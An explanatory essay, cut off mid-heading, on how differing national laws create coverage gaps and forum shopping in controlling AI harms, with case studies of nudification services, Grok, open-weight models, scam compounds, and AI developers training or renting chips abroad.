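# Coverage gaps and forum shopping: how differences between national laws affect the control of AI harms

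## What are coverage gaps and forum shopping, and why does the internet produce them?

A coverage gap exists when no authority has both the legal right and the practical power to stop a harmful act. Forum shopping means choosing where to set up, act or answer to a regulator because the rules or the regulator there are more favourable. Both are older than computers. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, describes merchants who docked a few miles along the coast, under another jurisdiction, to escape a king's tax. The internet made both much easier because a person in one country can now sell to a person in another, or injure one, without either of them travelling, while police, courts and bank supervisors still work mostly inside their own borders.

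Regulatory arbitrage is a related term for arranging a business so that a stricter rule does not apply, usually without breaking any law. Froomkin (1996) used it in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* to describe how people structure their messages or transactions to take advantage of a foreign regime. A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts such business with weaker rules, weaker enforcement or secrecy.

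Governments are adding AI laws to national laws that already differed. The European Union's AI Act is a general law on AI systems and models. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the first binding comprehensive AI law in a region where, according to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, most rules remain voluntary.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

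Lawyers call a state's authority over people and events its jurisdiction, and they divide it into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a state's courts to hear a case about it. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel someone by arrest, seizure, blocking or collecting a fine. A state can have one of these powers without the others, and this causes much of the legal trouble online.

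Of a state's legal powers, the power to make rules reaches furthest abroad. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* starts from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided a dispute between France and Turkey after a collision at sea. The court left states wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad. In practice states follow a narrower rule, under which a government normally has to show a recognised link: its territory, the nationality of the offender or the victim, or a threat to the state itself. The power to judge cases has less effect abroad because other states may refuse to recognise a judgment, though they seldom protest when a foreign court takes a case with a weak connection to its country.

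A state can rarely enforce its laws outside its own territory. The same *Lotus* ruling barred a state from using its power on another's territory unless a rule of international law permits it, so police cannot arrest a suspect abroad without the other government's consent. *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith's 1998 reply to writers who thought the internet ungovernable, gives the example of the island of Tobago, which can pass a law that purports to bind the whole world, but the law will matter only as far as Tobago can enforce it. Goldsmith said a country can enforce its law against someone if that person has a presence or assets there, if a foreign court agrees to enforce the judgment, or if a foreign government extradites the person. Extradition treaties usually require that both countries treat the act as a crime, and foreign courts often decline to enforce judgments that offend their own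 policy. If a seller has no office or money in the victim's country, that country must therefore rely on a foreign court or government to enforce its law.

The territorial limit on enforcement is not always clear. Some Western governments order internet companies that do business locally to hand over data stored abroad. These orders work without sending police across a border because the company is within the government's reach. Ryngaert regards their legality as unsettled.

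### What brings a law into play

A country's law applies to an event because some fact ties the event to that country. For an AI service, the main facts are where the company is established, where its servers are, where the developer trained the model, where the buyers are, and where the victim is. An actor can change any of these, but some are much harder to change than others.

Establishing a company in another country is mostly paperwork, and companies have long reincorporated to avoid mandatory laws. States can counter this in some cases. American sanctions rules apply to the foreign subsidiaries of American parent companies, despite other governments' protests. Ryngaert lists a rarer ground for jurisdiction, anti-evasion, which lets a state regulate someone who sets up a legal vehicle abroad purely to avoid its rules.

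Server location is an unpredictable basis for jurisdiction, and anyone who rents servers can easily change it. In 2013 a federal court in New York accepted jurisdiction over a foreign bribery case because the emails had passed through a US server. American courts have similarly based jurisdiction on dollar payments that cleared through a New York bank. Ryngaert objects on grounds of fair notice, since few people know what route their messages or payments take.

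A country can regulate training on its own soil, but a developer can respond by renting a data centre elsewhere. Training happens once, and the resulting model is a file. If the developer releases it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the place of training does not show where people are using it.

Large companies find the place of sale hardest to change, because leaving a market means losing its customers. The EU AI Act relies on this. *Article 2* applies the Act to providers who put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to foreign providers and deployers when people in the Union use their systems' output. The July 2026 amendments keep the market test, according to the text marked up by Osborne Clarke (2026). A firm can still try to avoid strict rules without leaving the market, and Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules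 Diverge* warns of companies that exploit permissive jurisdictions and reach the strict ones through intermediaries.

An offender cannot move a victim to another jurisdiction but can choose different victims. Some laws still apply based on who is affected. The Internet Society (2018) described the EU's data protection law as protecting European users' data wherever a company processes it. In criminal law, the victim's nationality is arguably the most controversial of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction, and it does not by itself give the victim's government practical control over the offender.

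Too many laws often apply to a single online act. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, points out that a single cybercrime can be legally located in several countries, because people in each of them can open the same criminal content. Germany and England narrow this by considering whether the publisher targeted local users.

### Three different failures

Complaints that AI is "unregulated" tend to run together situations that need different repairs.

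No law applies when the seller's country hasn't prohibited the act and the victim's country either has no rule against it or has one that doesn't cover people abroad. Closing this gap requires legislation.

In other cases a law applies but nobody can enforce it. The victim's country has legitimately made the act a crime, but the offender has no money or staff there and doesn't plan to visit. Cooperation from the place where the offender is, or pressure on a company the offender depends on, could help where another law in the victim's country would not.

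In other cases, several regulators could act and the firm picks the one it prefers. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes are a small example. These are national schemes in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will engage in "sandbox arbitrage", with some countries' schemes drawing far more interest than others. Providers would be choosing among supervisors, since the Act is the same across the Union.

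A coverage gap exists when a law is missing or cannot be enforced. Being able to choose a regulator does not create a gap, because some authority still has both the right and the power to act. The choice can do as much damage as a gap if the favoured regulator never acts, but the remedy is then to change who supervises whom.

### Those who hide and those who plan

Swire (2005), in *Elephants and mice revisited*, sorted online actors by how well they can avoid the law. Elephants are powerful, thick-skinned organisations with major operations in a country, and they cannot hide. Mice are small and mobile, and they reopen as soon as a host removes them from its server. Swire added that even one mouse is hard to stop and that there is usually more than one.

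Someone who runs a nudification service, a website or app that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image, will usually break the law and hide. (The EU's ban on such apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.) A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has its lawyers read the law and then arranges its affairs, often in public, so that the stricter rule applies to somebody else.

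Swire tried to explain why so few of the many possible disputes over whose law governs the internet reached court. Part of his answer was that "mice", his term for small, mobile actors online, disguise their identity, hide their assets and rarely appear in court. A low number of court cases is therefore poor evidence that the law is working.

### The comparison with offshore finance

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) raised an early worry that AI businesses would combine all these moves. He imagined a firm that wants to make election misinformation and sell it to a party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm in a data centre leased in Brazil, using training data from a country with weak privacy law. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum argued that AI, like money, crosses borders almost instantly, is hard for investigators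 to find or seize, and requires several governments for every inquiry. Efforts against money laundering have had limited success, and he expected little better for AI.

His supporting example is shipping. Owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to avoid costly safety and labour rules, even though ships are enormous and easy to track. He reasoned that avoiding rules would be even easier with software. This is only half convincing. A ship's visibility matters little when the rules depend on where it is registered, because registration is paperwork. A rule that applied where the cargo is sold would be harder to avoid, so the comparison holds for AI only to the extent that legislators tie their rules to something as easy to move as a ship's registration. Nussbaum also granted that the most effective AI systems of 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose.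 His forecast depended on models becoming smaller and spreading to owners with less to lose.

### One image service, five countries

A simpler invented case shows who has the power to act. A company registered in country A sells AI-made sexual images of real people. It rents servers in B, and a bank in C collects its payments. The company uses an open-weight model from a developer in D, and one of the people pictured lives in E.

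| Country | What is there | What its authorities could do | What may stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company | Strike it off the register, arrest its owner | The act may be legal there, and the owner may live elsewhere |
| B | The servers | Order the host to cut the service off, seize data | The seller can rent servers in another country |
| C | The bank | Freeze the account | C may have no law against the images |
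| D | The model's developer | Set conditions for future releases | Copies already downloaded keep working |
| E | The victim | Charge the seller, block the site locally, punish local customers | Nothing of the seller's is there to seize |

E has the clearest right to act but the least power over the seller. A, B and C could each take something away from the seller, but they may have no rule against the images or no interest in a foreigner's complaint. Five governments have a connection to the case, yet it can happen that none of them acts, because the right and the power to act belong to different governments.

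Goldsmith would have been more optimistic about E. A country can act on people and property within its borders, for instance by penalising local users or requiring local internet providers to screen content. It can also press an intermediary, a company that others need in order to operate online, such as a card network, an app store or a cloud provider. Intermediaries often do business in E even when the seller does not. These measures don't end evasion, but Goldsmith's test was whether a measure makes the activity difficult or expensive enough, and he thought few regulations anywhere would pass a stricter test. His argument fits best where the harm comes from local users' access to the content, as with gambling or pornography. The person in the photograph is harmed even if every customer lives abroad, and in that case blocking the site in E does very little.

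### A simple decision rule

A toy calculation makes the talk of costs more concrete. It is an illustration with made-up numbers and not a finding about anyone. Suppose an actor compares three options and takes the cheapest:

- comply, at cost C;
- stay and break the rule, at an expected cost of p × F, the chance of a penalty times its size;
- move, at R + M + q × F, which is the cost of relocating, plus the market lost by leaving, plus a smaller expected penalty, since some chance q of punishment remains.

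Let C = 10, F = 30, p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and R = 2. An anonymous seller loses almost nothing by leaving (M = 1), while a large developer loses a great deal (M = 100).

| | Comply | Stay and break the rule | Move | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous seller | 10 | 15 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | Move |
| Large developer | 10 | 15 | 2 + 100 + 3 = 105 | Comply |

The same law and fine keep one of them in place and displace the other. Displacement happens when a rule tightens and an activity moves to a less regulated place or form instead of ending.

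Larger fines do little to stop the seller from moving here. Doubling the fine F to 60 raises the seller's cost of moving only to 9, still below the 10 for complying, and F has to exceed 70 before complying is cheaper. With the original fine, raising q from 0.1 to 0.25 is enough, because moving then costs 10.5. Anything that raises M above 7 also works, such as a payment block that follows the seller to the new address.

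M is 100 only if the law applies to sales in the country, wherever the seller is based. If the law covers only companies established in the country, the developer can leave and keep selling to the same customers, so M is zero and moving costs at most 5. Whether a large market gives a government any leverage therefore depends on what triggers the law.

The rule simplifies a good deal. A seller whose product is illegal can comply only by closing, so C may be far above 10. A seller who hides well faces a lower p at home. At p = 0.1, staying and breaking the rule costs 3, so the seller has no reason to move. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in a 2025 essay for ProMarket, describe a fuller version in which governments respond. A company chooses to comply or evade, the regulator then decides whether to step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and the company may finally leave the market.

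### Races to the bottom and to the top

If enough firms can move cheaply, governments may begin to compete for them. They may loosen their rules to attract or keep business, which is called a race to the bottom. Competition can also push standards up, in a race to the top, for example because firms and customers prefer a place whose rules they trust. Nussbaum expected a race to the bottom for AI, and so does Marwala, who fears that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage.

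Companies also use the prediction to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. The paper replies that China, the rival in many such arguments, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before a model is deployed.

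Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed the research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules in *Regulatory Races*. They argued that a race happens only if firms move in response to differences in regulation and governments shape their rules to affect those moves. Both conditions rarely held. Much more often, domestic politics kept the rules different from place to place. Where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race.

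This is good evidence against assuming that standards generally fall. It is less reassuring about sellers of harmful services, because a coverage gap can exist without jurisdictions competing to loosen their rules. A seller who can move at almost no cost needs only one jurisdiction that never tightened its rules.

### Two remedies, and the case for leaving some differences alone

One remedy is a minimum standard that many jurisdictions agree to write into their own law, with each free to go further. Marwala proposes something similar for AI, in which governments would recognise one another's core safety standards and developers would keep auditable records of how they trained and tested their models. In the toy calculation, a shared minimum raises q because the place the seller moves to now punishes the act too. The weakness is that a jurisdiction may stay outside the standard. It could be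 a small haven, as with tax, or a major power.

The alternative is extraterritorial reach, one jurisdiction's ability to change conduct outside its territory. It works mainly by making compliance a condition of access to a large market. Lancieri and colleagues illustrated this "Brussels Effect" with Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide when the EU required them. Extraterritorial reach doesn't require a treaty, but the target must want something the jurisdiction controls. A seller with no customers, bank or supplier there can ignore its rules. Lancieri and colleagues thought both outcomes unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They expected governments to insist on their own rules where strategic interests are strongest and to cooperate selectively elsewhere.

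Identical law everywhere is not an obvious goal either. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, treats the problem as a trade-off in which reducing arbitrage can increase fragmentation. Lancieri and colleagues also describe a "benign fragmentation", in which countries tolerate some evasion so that each can follow its own values, and they think it can work as long as compliance stays cheap. Froomkin went further in 1996 and predicted that arbitrage over the internet would, on balance, favour openness and freedom.

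That prediction looks too optimistic in a world with image-abuse sites, but the idea behind it persists. Radio Free Europe broadcast into the Soviet bloc from western Europe, beyond the reach of the governments that wanted to silence it. For those governments, this was also a coverage gap. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law applies even to offences that non-residents commit abroad. Any method that helps a country enforce its laws across borders would help enforce the Hong Kong law as readily as a ban on abusive images.

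## How do sellers of harmful AI services use borders?

Real services look much like the invented five-country image seller. Nudification services are the best documented, because city lawyers, prosecutors and journalists have tried to find out who owns them.

### Where the operators are

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, before his office had identified all of them. By March 2025 it had identified more, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) lists five companies and five individuals. One company had its main office in Los Angeles, one was in New Mexico, and one had its registered office in Norwich, England. The other two were Estonian and gave the same two addresses in Tallinn. Two of the individuals lived in Spain, and the others lived in Illinois,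 Estonia and China. The complaint also allows for up to fifty unidentified defendants.

Most of these places are not havens, since England, Estonia, Spain and California have working courts, and the complaint alleges that several of the sites made sexual images of children as well as adults. The operators didn't need a country without laws as long as no one in their own country investigated them. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that his office was surprised to find that no one had gone after the sites before. The list is a skewed sample, though, because it contains only the operators whom investigators managed to name, and anyone who chose a location more carefully is probably still unnamed.

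A second lawsuit involves a more carefully planned operation. A 17-year-old from New Jersey sued over a service that she says a classmate used to "undress" a photo of her at the beach. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, her complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus. New Jersey 101.5 reported that she also alleges people used the service to make abuse images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17. The company, the alleged operators and the known victims are in four jurisdictions.

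Even the ownership is uncertain. San Francisco's lawyers had attributed the same service to the Los Angeles company "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes something but hasn't confirmed it. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* describes finding the defendants as a challenge in itself. Both major app stores had removed the service by then, but it was still available to anyone on the web.

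Users are much easier to find than sellers, since they often know the victim. In 2024 a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over AI-made nude images of girls they went to school with, but the tool they had used stayed online, Fortune (2024) reported. Victims can rarely pursue the seller. Chiu said it is almost impossible to work out which site produced a given image.

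### What the lawsuits and seizures achieved

San Francisco sued under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the sites were doing unlawful business in the city. That gave a California court a basis for hearing the case against people in Tallinn or Norwich. Making them obey the court was harder, and the results so far depend heavily on where each defendant was.

The New Mexico company settled first. It accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By February 2026 the defendant in Illinois had settled too. Chiu told Mantzarlis he expected the English company and both Estonian ones to lose by default judgment, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't answer the case. His office was still trying to deliver the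 court papers to the defendant in China.

Both settlements came from people inside the United States. A default judgment against a company in Tallinn faces the limit Goldsmith described, and has little effect unless the company has assets in the United States or an Estonian court helps enforce it.

The count of closed sites may also include some that are blocked only in California. Chiu put the count at 11 by February 2026, "at least in California", and his office had earlier described ten sites as offline or no longer accessible in the state. An operator who blocks Californian visitors has met San Francisco's demands but can keep selling to everyone else. Some of the sites went down because companies that register domain names chose to cooperate, so the city did not always need the owner's cooperation.

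In September 2026, New York prosecutors used a court order to seize the domains of 12 sites selling AI-made pornography of about 1,200 real people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Prosecutors can seize a domain without the owner being present if the order binds whoever controls the domain record. The owner loses the address but may keep the files, software and customers. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reported that the seizures began with one victim's complaint, that prosecutors had charged nobody, and that the district attorney acknowledged many more sites were operating.

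Chiu later turned to the intermediaries, demanding in July 2026 that Apple and Google remove 13 apps. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google*, Google removed all five of the apps in its store and Apple removed three of its eight.

Foreign sellers are sometimes jailed. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reported that a Ukrainian developer spent a year in jail in New York for running a site that used AI to fake identity documents. In a case that did not involve AI, French and American authorities closed sites that traded in stolen intimate pictures of over 17,000 women and arrested two brothers in France, according to CNA's *Platform that sold stolen sexual images of women and girls shut* (2026). In both cases, a government with an interest in acting was able to arrest the suspects. The siblings in Minsk are harder for an American court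 to reach while they stay there.

### The European ban

The lawsuits rely on general laws about unfair business or the distribution of images, but the EU has now banned the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and both have applied since 2 December 2026.

One rule covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

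The ban binds providers and deployers differently. A provider, who puts a system on the market, breaks it in either of two situations:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second situation covers general image tools whose makers never advertised them for abuse. A deployer, someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use from a deployer's duties, so a pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo would normally fall under national criminal law instead.

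The regulation does not cover cartoons, clothing try-on apps that expose nothing, or medical uses. It also permits edits to an existing intimate image that don't make it more revealing or explicit. A service built to make sexual images of real people can in principle stay legal, but its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

Like the rest of the Act, the ban binds providers based abroad. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For small companies the Act uses whichever figure is lower, so a service with yearly sales of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. That is still a large sum for a small operator, but the authorities may not be able to collect it.

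National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission also has authority over systems embedded in the largest online platforms. A national authority will usually supervise a stand-alone site that runs on someone else's model. The central regulator therefore oversees the best-known companies, while much of the work of finding anonymous operators is left to member states, whose resources vary.

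On the first day, the Commission also asked Google Search, Meta and the two big app stores what they were doing about such apps. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### A test on the first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, Indicator, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were accessible from both Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide.

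The two reporters then tested the ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, because they didn't want to use a real person's photo without consent. None rejected it over its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main concession to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm they had consent.

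A checkbox of this kind records what the uploader claims. The person in the photo has not agreed to anything and may never learn that the site exists. Such a checkbox seems unlikely to meet the regulation's standard, though no authority or court has yet ruled on it.

The test provides little evidence about whether the ban will work. No regulator could have investigated and fined an operator by the first morning, so the nine reachable sites are better read as a baseline for later comparison. The October traffic also predates the ban. Without a matching check from November, nobody can tell whether the tenth site was missing because of the law or for an unrelated reason. A list of the ten largest websites also leaves out apps and smaller services, where users might move if the large sites closed.

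The ban protects identifiable people, and the synthetic test photo didn't show one, so the nude results didn't by themselves prove a violation. A site with a working check that blocks real faces might still have accepted this photo. Nothing suggests that any of the sites has such a check, but the test couldn't rule it out. Mantzarlis and Shultz recognised this and proposed that regulators either get full access to how the services process uploads or set up a legally protected way to test them with real photos donated for the purpose.

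In the traffic figures, about one visit in six came from the EU, so an operator who blocked every EU visitor would lose roughly that share of the audience. That loss is modest compared with what a large developer would give up by leaving the EU.

### Grok, a provider with an address

In January 2026, regulators faced a very different opponent, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose chatbot Grok is built into his social network X. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Grok's image generator arrived on X in December 2025 and that users were soon producing sexualised pictures of real people, including teenagers.

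Governments responded within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

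X changed the product in mid-January, announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing and that it would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks of their blocks, after the company gave them assurances.

These governments all knew where to find xAI. So did a victim's lawyers, who filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 23 January in the California district where the company resides. xAI also had users, advertisers and a reputation in every country that objected, so blocking Grok hurt the company, whereas an anonymous site may lose very little when one country blocks it.

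Part of X's response still varied by country. A company that disables a function only where the law forbids it can obey each government while leaving people elsewhere with only the protection their own law gives them. The restriction also does little for a woman in a country that forbids the function if someone uploads her picture in a country that allows it.

The Council and Parliament added the EU ban in 2026, although it was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The timing suggests that Grok helped prompt the ban, but nudification apps were already a known problem. Minnesota banned nudification technology from 1 August, with fines of $500,000 per violation, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reported. xAI asked a federal judge to suspend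 the law. He refused, finding that the balance heavily favoured the state's interest in protecting the public, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

In *nudification*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Moody reasonably object that the Minnesota law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and that the law applies even when the person shown has consented. The EU's version avoids the second problem by making consent part of the definition. An anonymous seller is unlikely to bring a free-speech case, since that would mean appearing in court. A company like xAI can bring one, so identifiable providers are also the ones who test whether a law is too broad.

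Authorities can quickly hold a provider with a known address to account, but how much the provider must do may remain unsettled. In November 2026, ten months after the first blocks, Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company SpaceX, alleging that abusive images continued to spread. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. According to Barmann, the company told the Associated Press that such material has no place on X or in Grok and that people who try to create it should be prosecuted.

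### What changes when anyone can download the model

xAI could alter Grok because Grok runs on computers it controls. A provider in that position can filter requests, check images before showing them, suspend abusive accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. Regulators can order it to do these things and then look at whether it has.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, their copy can run without a connection to the developer. The developer can't see what people use it for, switch it off, or force anyone to install a safer version. A court can order the developer to make its next release safer, but the order won't change copies that people already have.

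Users can also retrain an openly released model. The San Francisco City Attorney describes how people trained such image models on pornographic pictures until the models were very good at producing more. Some developers added safeguards to later releases, but the old versions and modified copies of them kept circulating. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the labels are right, closing Alibaba's own service would not affect those sites.

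The EU ban only partly covers this. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model on its own is not a system. If a developer openly releases a complete system, the second test is whether users can make the forbidden images without significant technical modification. Retraining a model on pornography may well count as significant. The regulation also requires corrective measures to be reasonable for the way a provider released its system, with open-source release as an example. That is sensible, since no one can recall a file from thousands of private computers, but it means the developer's duties weaken once it no longer controls the system.

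Someone who builds a website around a downloaded model becomes a provider, so an authority can issue an order against them, but finding them is difficult. The website also needs a host, a domain name and usually a way to take payment, and the authority can put pressure on the companies that supply these. Someone who runs the model at home for private use needs none of these services. There is then no provider to order, and the police have to find the user, usually after the images have spread.

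Three teenagers in Tennessee sued in March 2026 over images that they say came from outside apps powered by Grok. A company can cut off an app that depends on its hosted model, but Alibaba cannot cut off a site that runs its own copy of Qwen.

### Fraud from scam compounds

Criminal groups that run scam compounds usually defraud people in other countries. The compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where hundreds or thousands of people work deceiving strangers online. Traffickers lured many of these workers with false job offers and then held them by force.

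In its April 2025 report *Inflection Point*, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses to such fraud in East and Southeast Asia at up to $37 billion in 2023. Interpol, the international police organisation, reported in June 2025 that traffickers had brought people from 66 countries into scam centres. About three quarters of the trafficked people in its data had gone to Southeast Asia, but Interpol also saw possible new centres in the Middle East, West Africa and Central America.

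AI makes scam compounds easier to run across languages. Interpol found a growing number of cases in which AI was used to produce convincing job advertisements that draw workers in, or false photos and profiles for romance scams and sexual blackmail. But the compounds were already a large industry before generative AI worked well. The loss figures cover all such fraud, and nobody has measured how much of it AI is responsible for.

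The coverage gap also has a different cause here. The host state has the legal right to raid a compound, and the local authorities almost certainly know where it is, because it is a cluster of buildings with electricity, guards and hundreds of staff. But in parts of Myanmar the government doesn't control the territory, and elsewhere officials may profit from leaving the compound alone. Police in the victim's country can trace some of the money and ask for help, but they can't raid the compound themselves. The new UN convention on cybercrime may make requests for help easier.

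When governments raid compounds, the operators often move. The UN drugs office described groups shifting from places under pressure to remoter parts of Southeast Asia, and setting up in Africa, the Pacific and elsewhere. Moving a compound costs far more than renting a new server, because the group needs new buildings, guards and local protection. Groups have repeatedly paid to move, which suggests the fraud is very profitable.

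## Do AI developers move to escape regulation?

Unlike scam groups, companies that train AI models have mostly just talked about moving. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later made Ireland its European base.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. It wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. The governor vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost. California passed a narrower law,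 SB 53, in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Few of those founders run companies comparable to frontier AI developers, and Tech Nation linked the trend to shortages of AI specialists and growth capital. Founders can also say they are considering a move without committing to one.

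A developer can move some of its activities without moving the others. It can train a model in one country, rent computers in another, register its headquarters in a third and choose not to launch in a fourth.

### Training abroad

The photo agency Getty Images sued in the English High Court against Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures from the web without consent and trained the model on them. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and near the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there and dropped the claim (*Getty Images v Stability AI*, High Court, 2025).

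In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge never decided whether the training would have been lawful in England. She dismissed the training claim in December and required the order to state that Getty had pursued it up to closing submissions and then abandoned it, to prevent anyone from later suggesting that a court had ruled on it.

Getty's second argument concerned goods made abroad. British law can treat an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have broken copyright, so a manufacturer can't escape the law by copying books overseas and shipping them in. Getty said Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of this kind.

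The judge accepted part of this argument, holding that an article can be purely electronic, even if it exists only in cloud storage. But she also held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never stored Getty's photographs. Supplying the model in Britain was therefore lawful on this point. Gringras and Righini (2025), two lawyers at the firm Sidley, concluded in *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies training outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it".

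The Court of Appeal may overturn that conclusion. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the statute. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing, held in November 2026.

Stability was still held liable in Britain for some trade mark infringement, because its model could produce pictures carrying Getty's watermark for users there, and the judge refused it permission to appeal that finding. Getty has refiled its American lawsuit in northern California and alleges there, according to Mills & Reeve, that the training took place in the United States. Training abroad changed which country's courts could hear the main complaint. The English case did not depend on why Stability trained abroad, so it is not evidence that the company was trying to avoid English law. It does show that a rule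 about training achieves little if it covers only training done within the country.

### Renting restricted chips

American export controls have given Chinese developers a clear motive to use computing power abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The original controls mostly didn't cover a Chinese company that rents time on such chips in Malaysia, because the company doesn't import them.

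The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, carrying training data to a data centre where their employer had rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. They leased the capacity from foreign owners, a generally legal practice that is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense.

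Governments responded unevenly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop China from using third countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Instead, it warned data-centre operators that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country, but the requirement doesn't cover customers who use chips that stay in Malaysia. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

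Companies can also get access to finished models through foreign subsidiaries. A supplier that checks only where a customer is registered will miss who owns it. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. Washington had briefly used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and then went back to letting each company decide which customers posed a security risk.

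These are the best-documented cases of AI developers relocating something because of a rule. But the developers were moving to get scarce chips, and the rule they avoided was about national security. A developer avoiding a costly safety test might do the same if renting abroad were as easy, but we can't tell from the chip cases.

### Moving the headquarters

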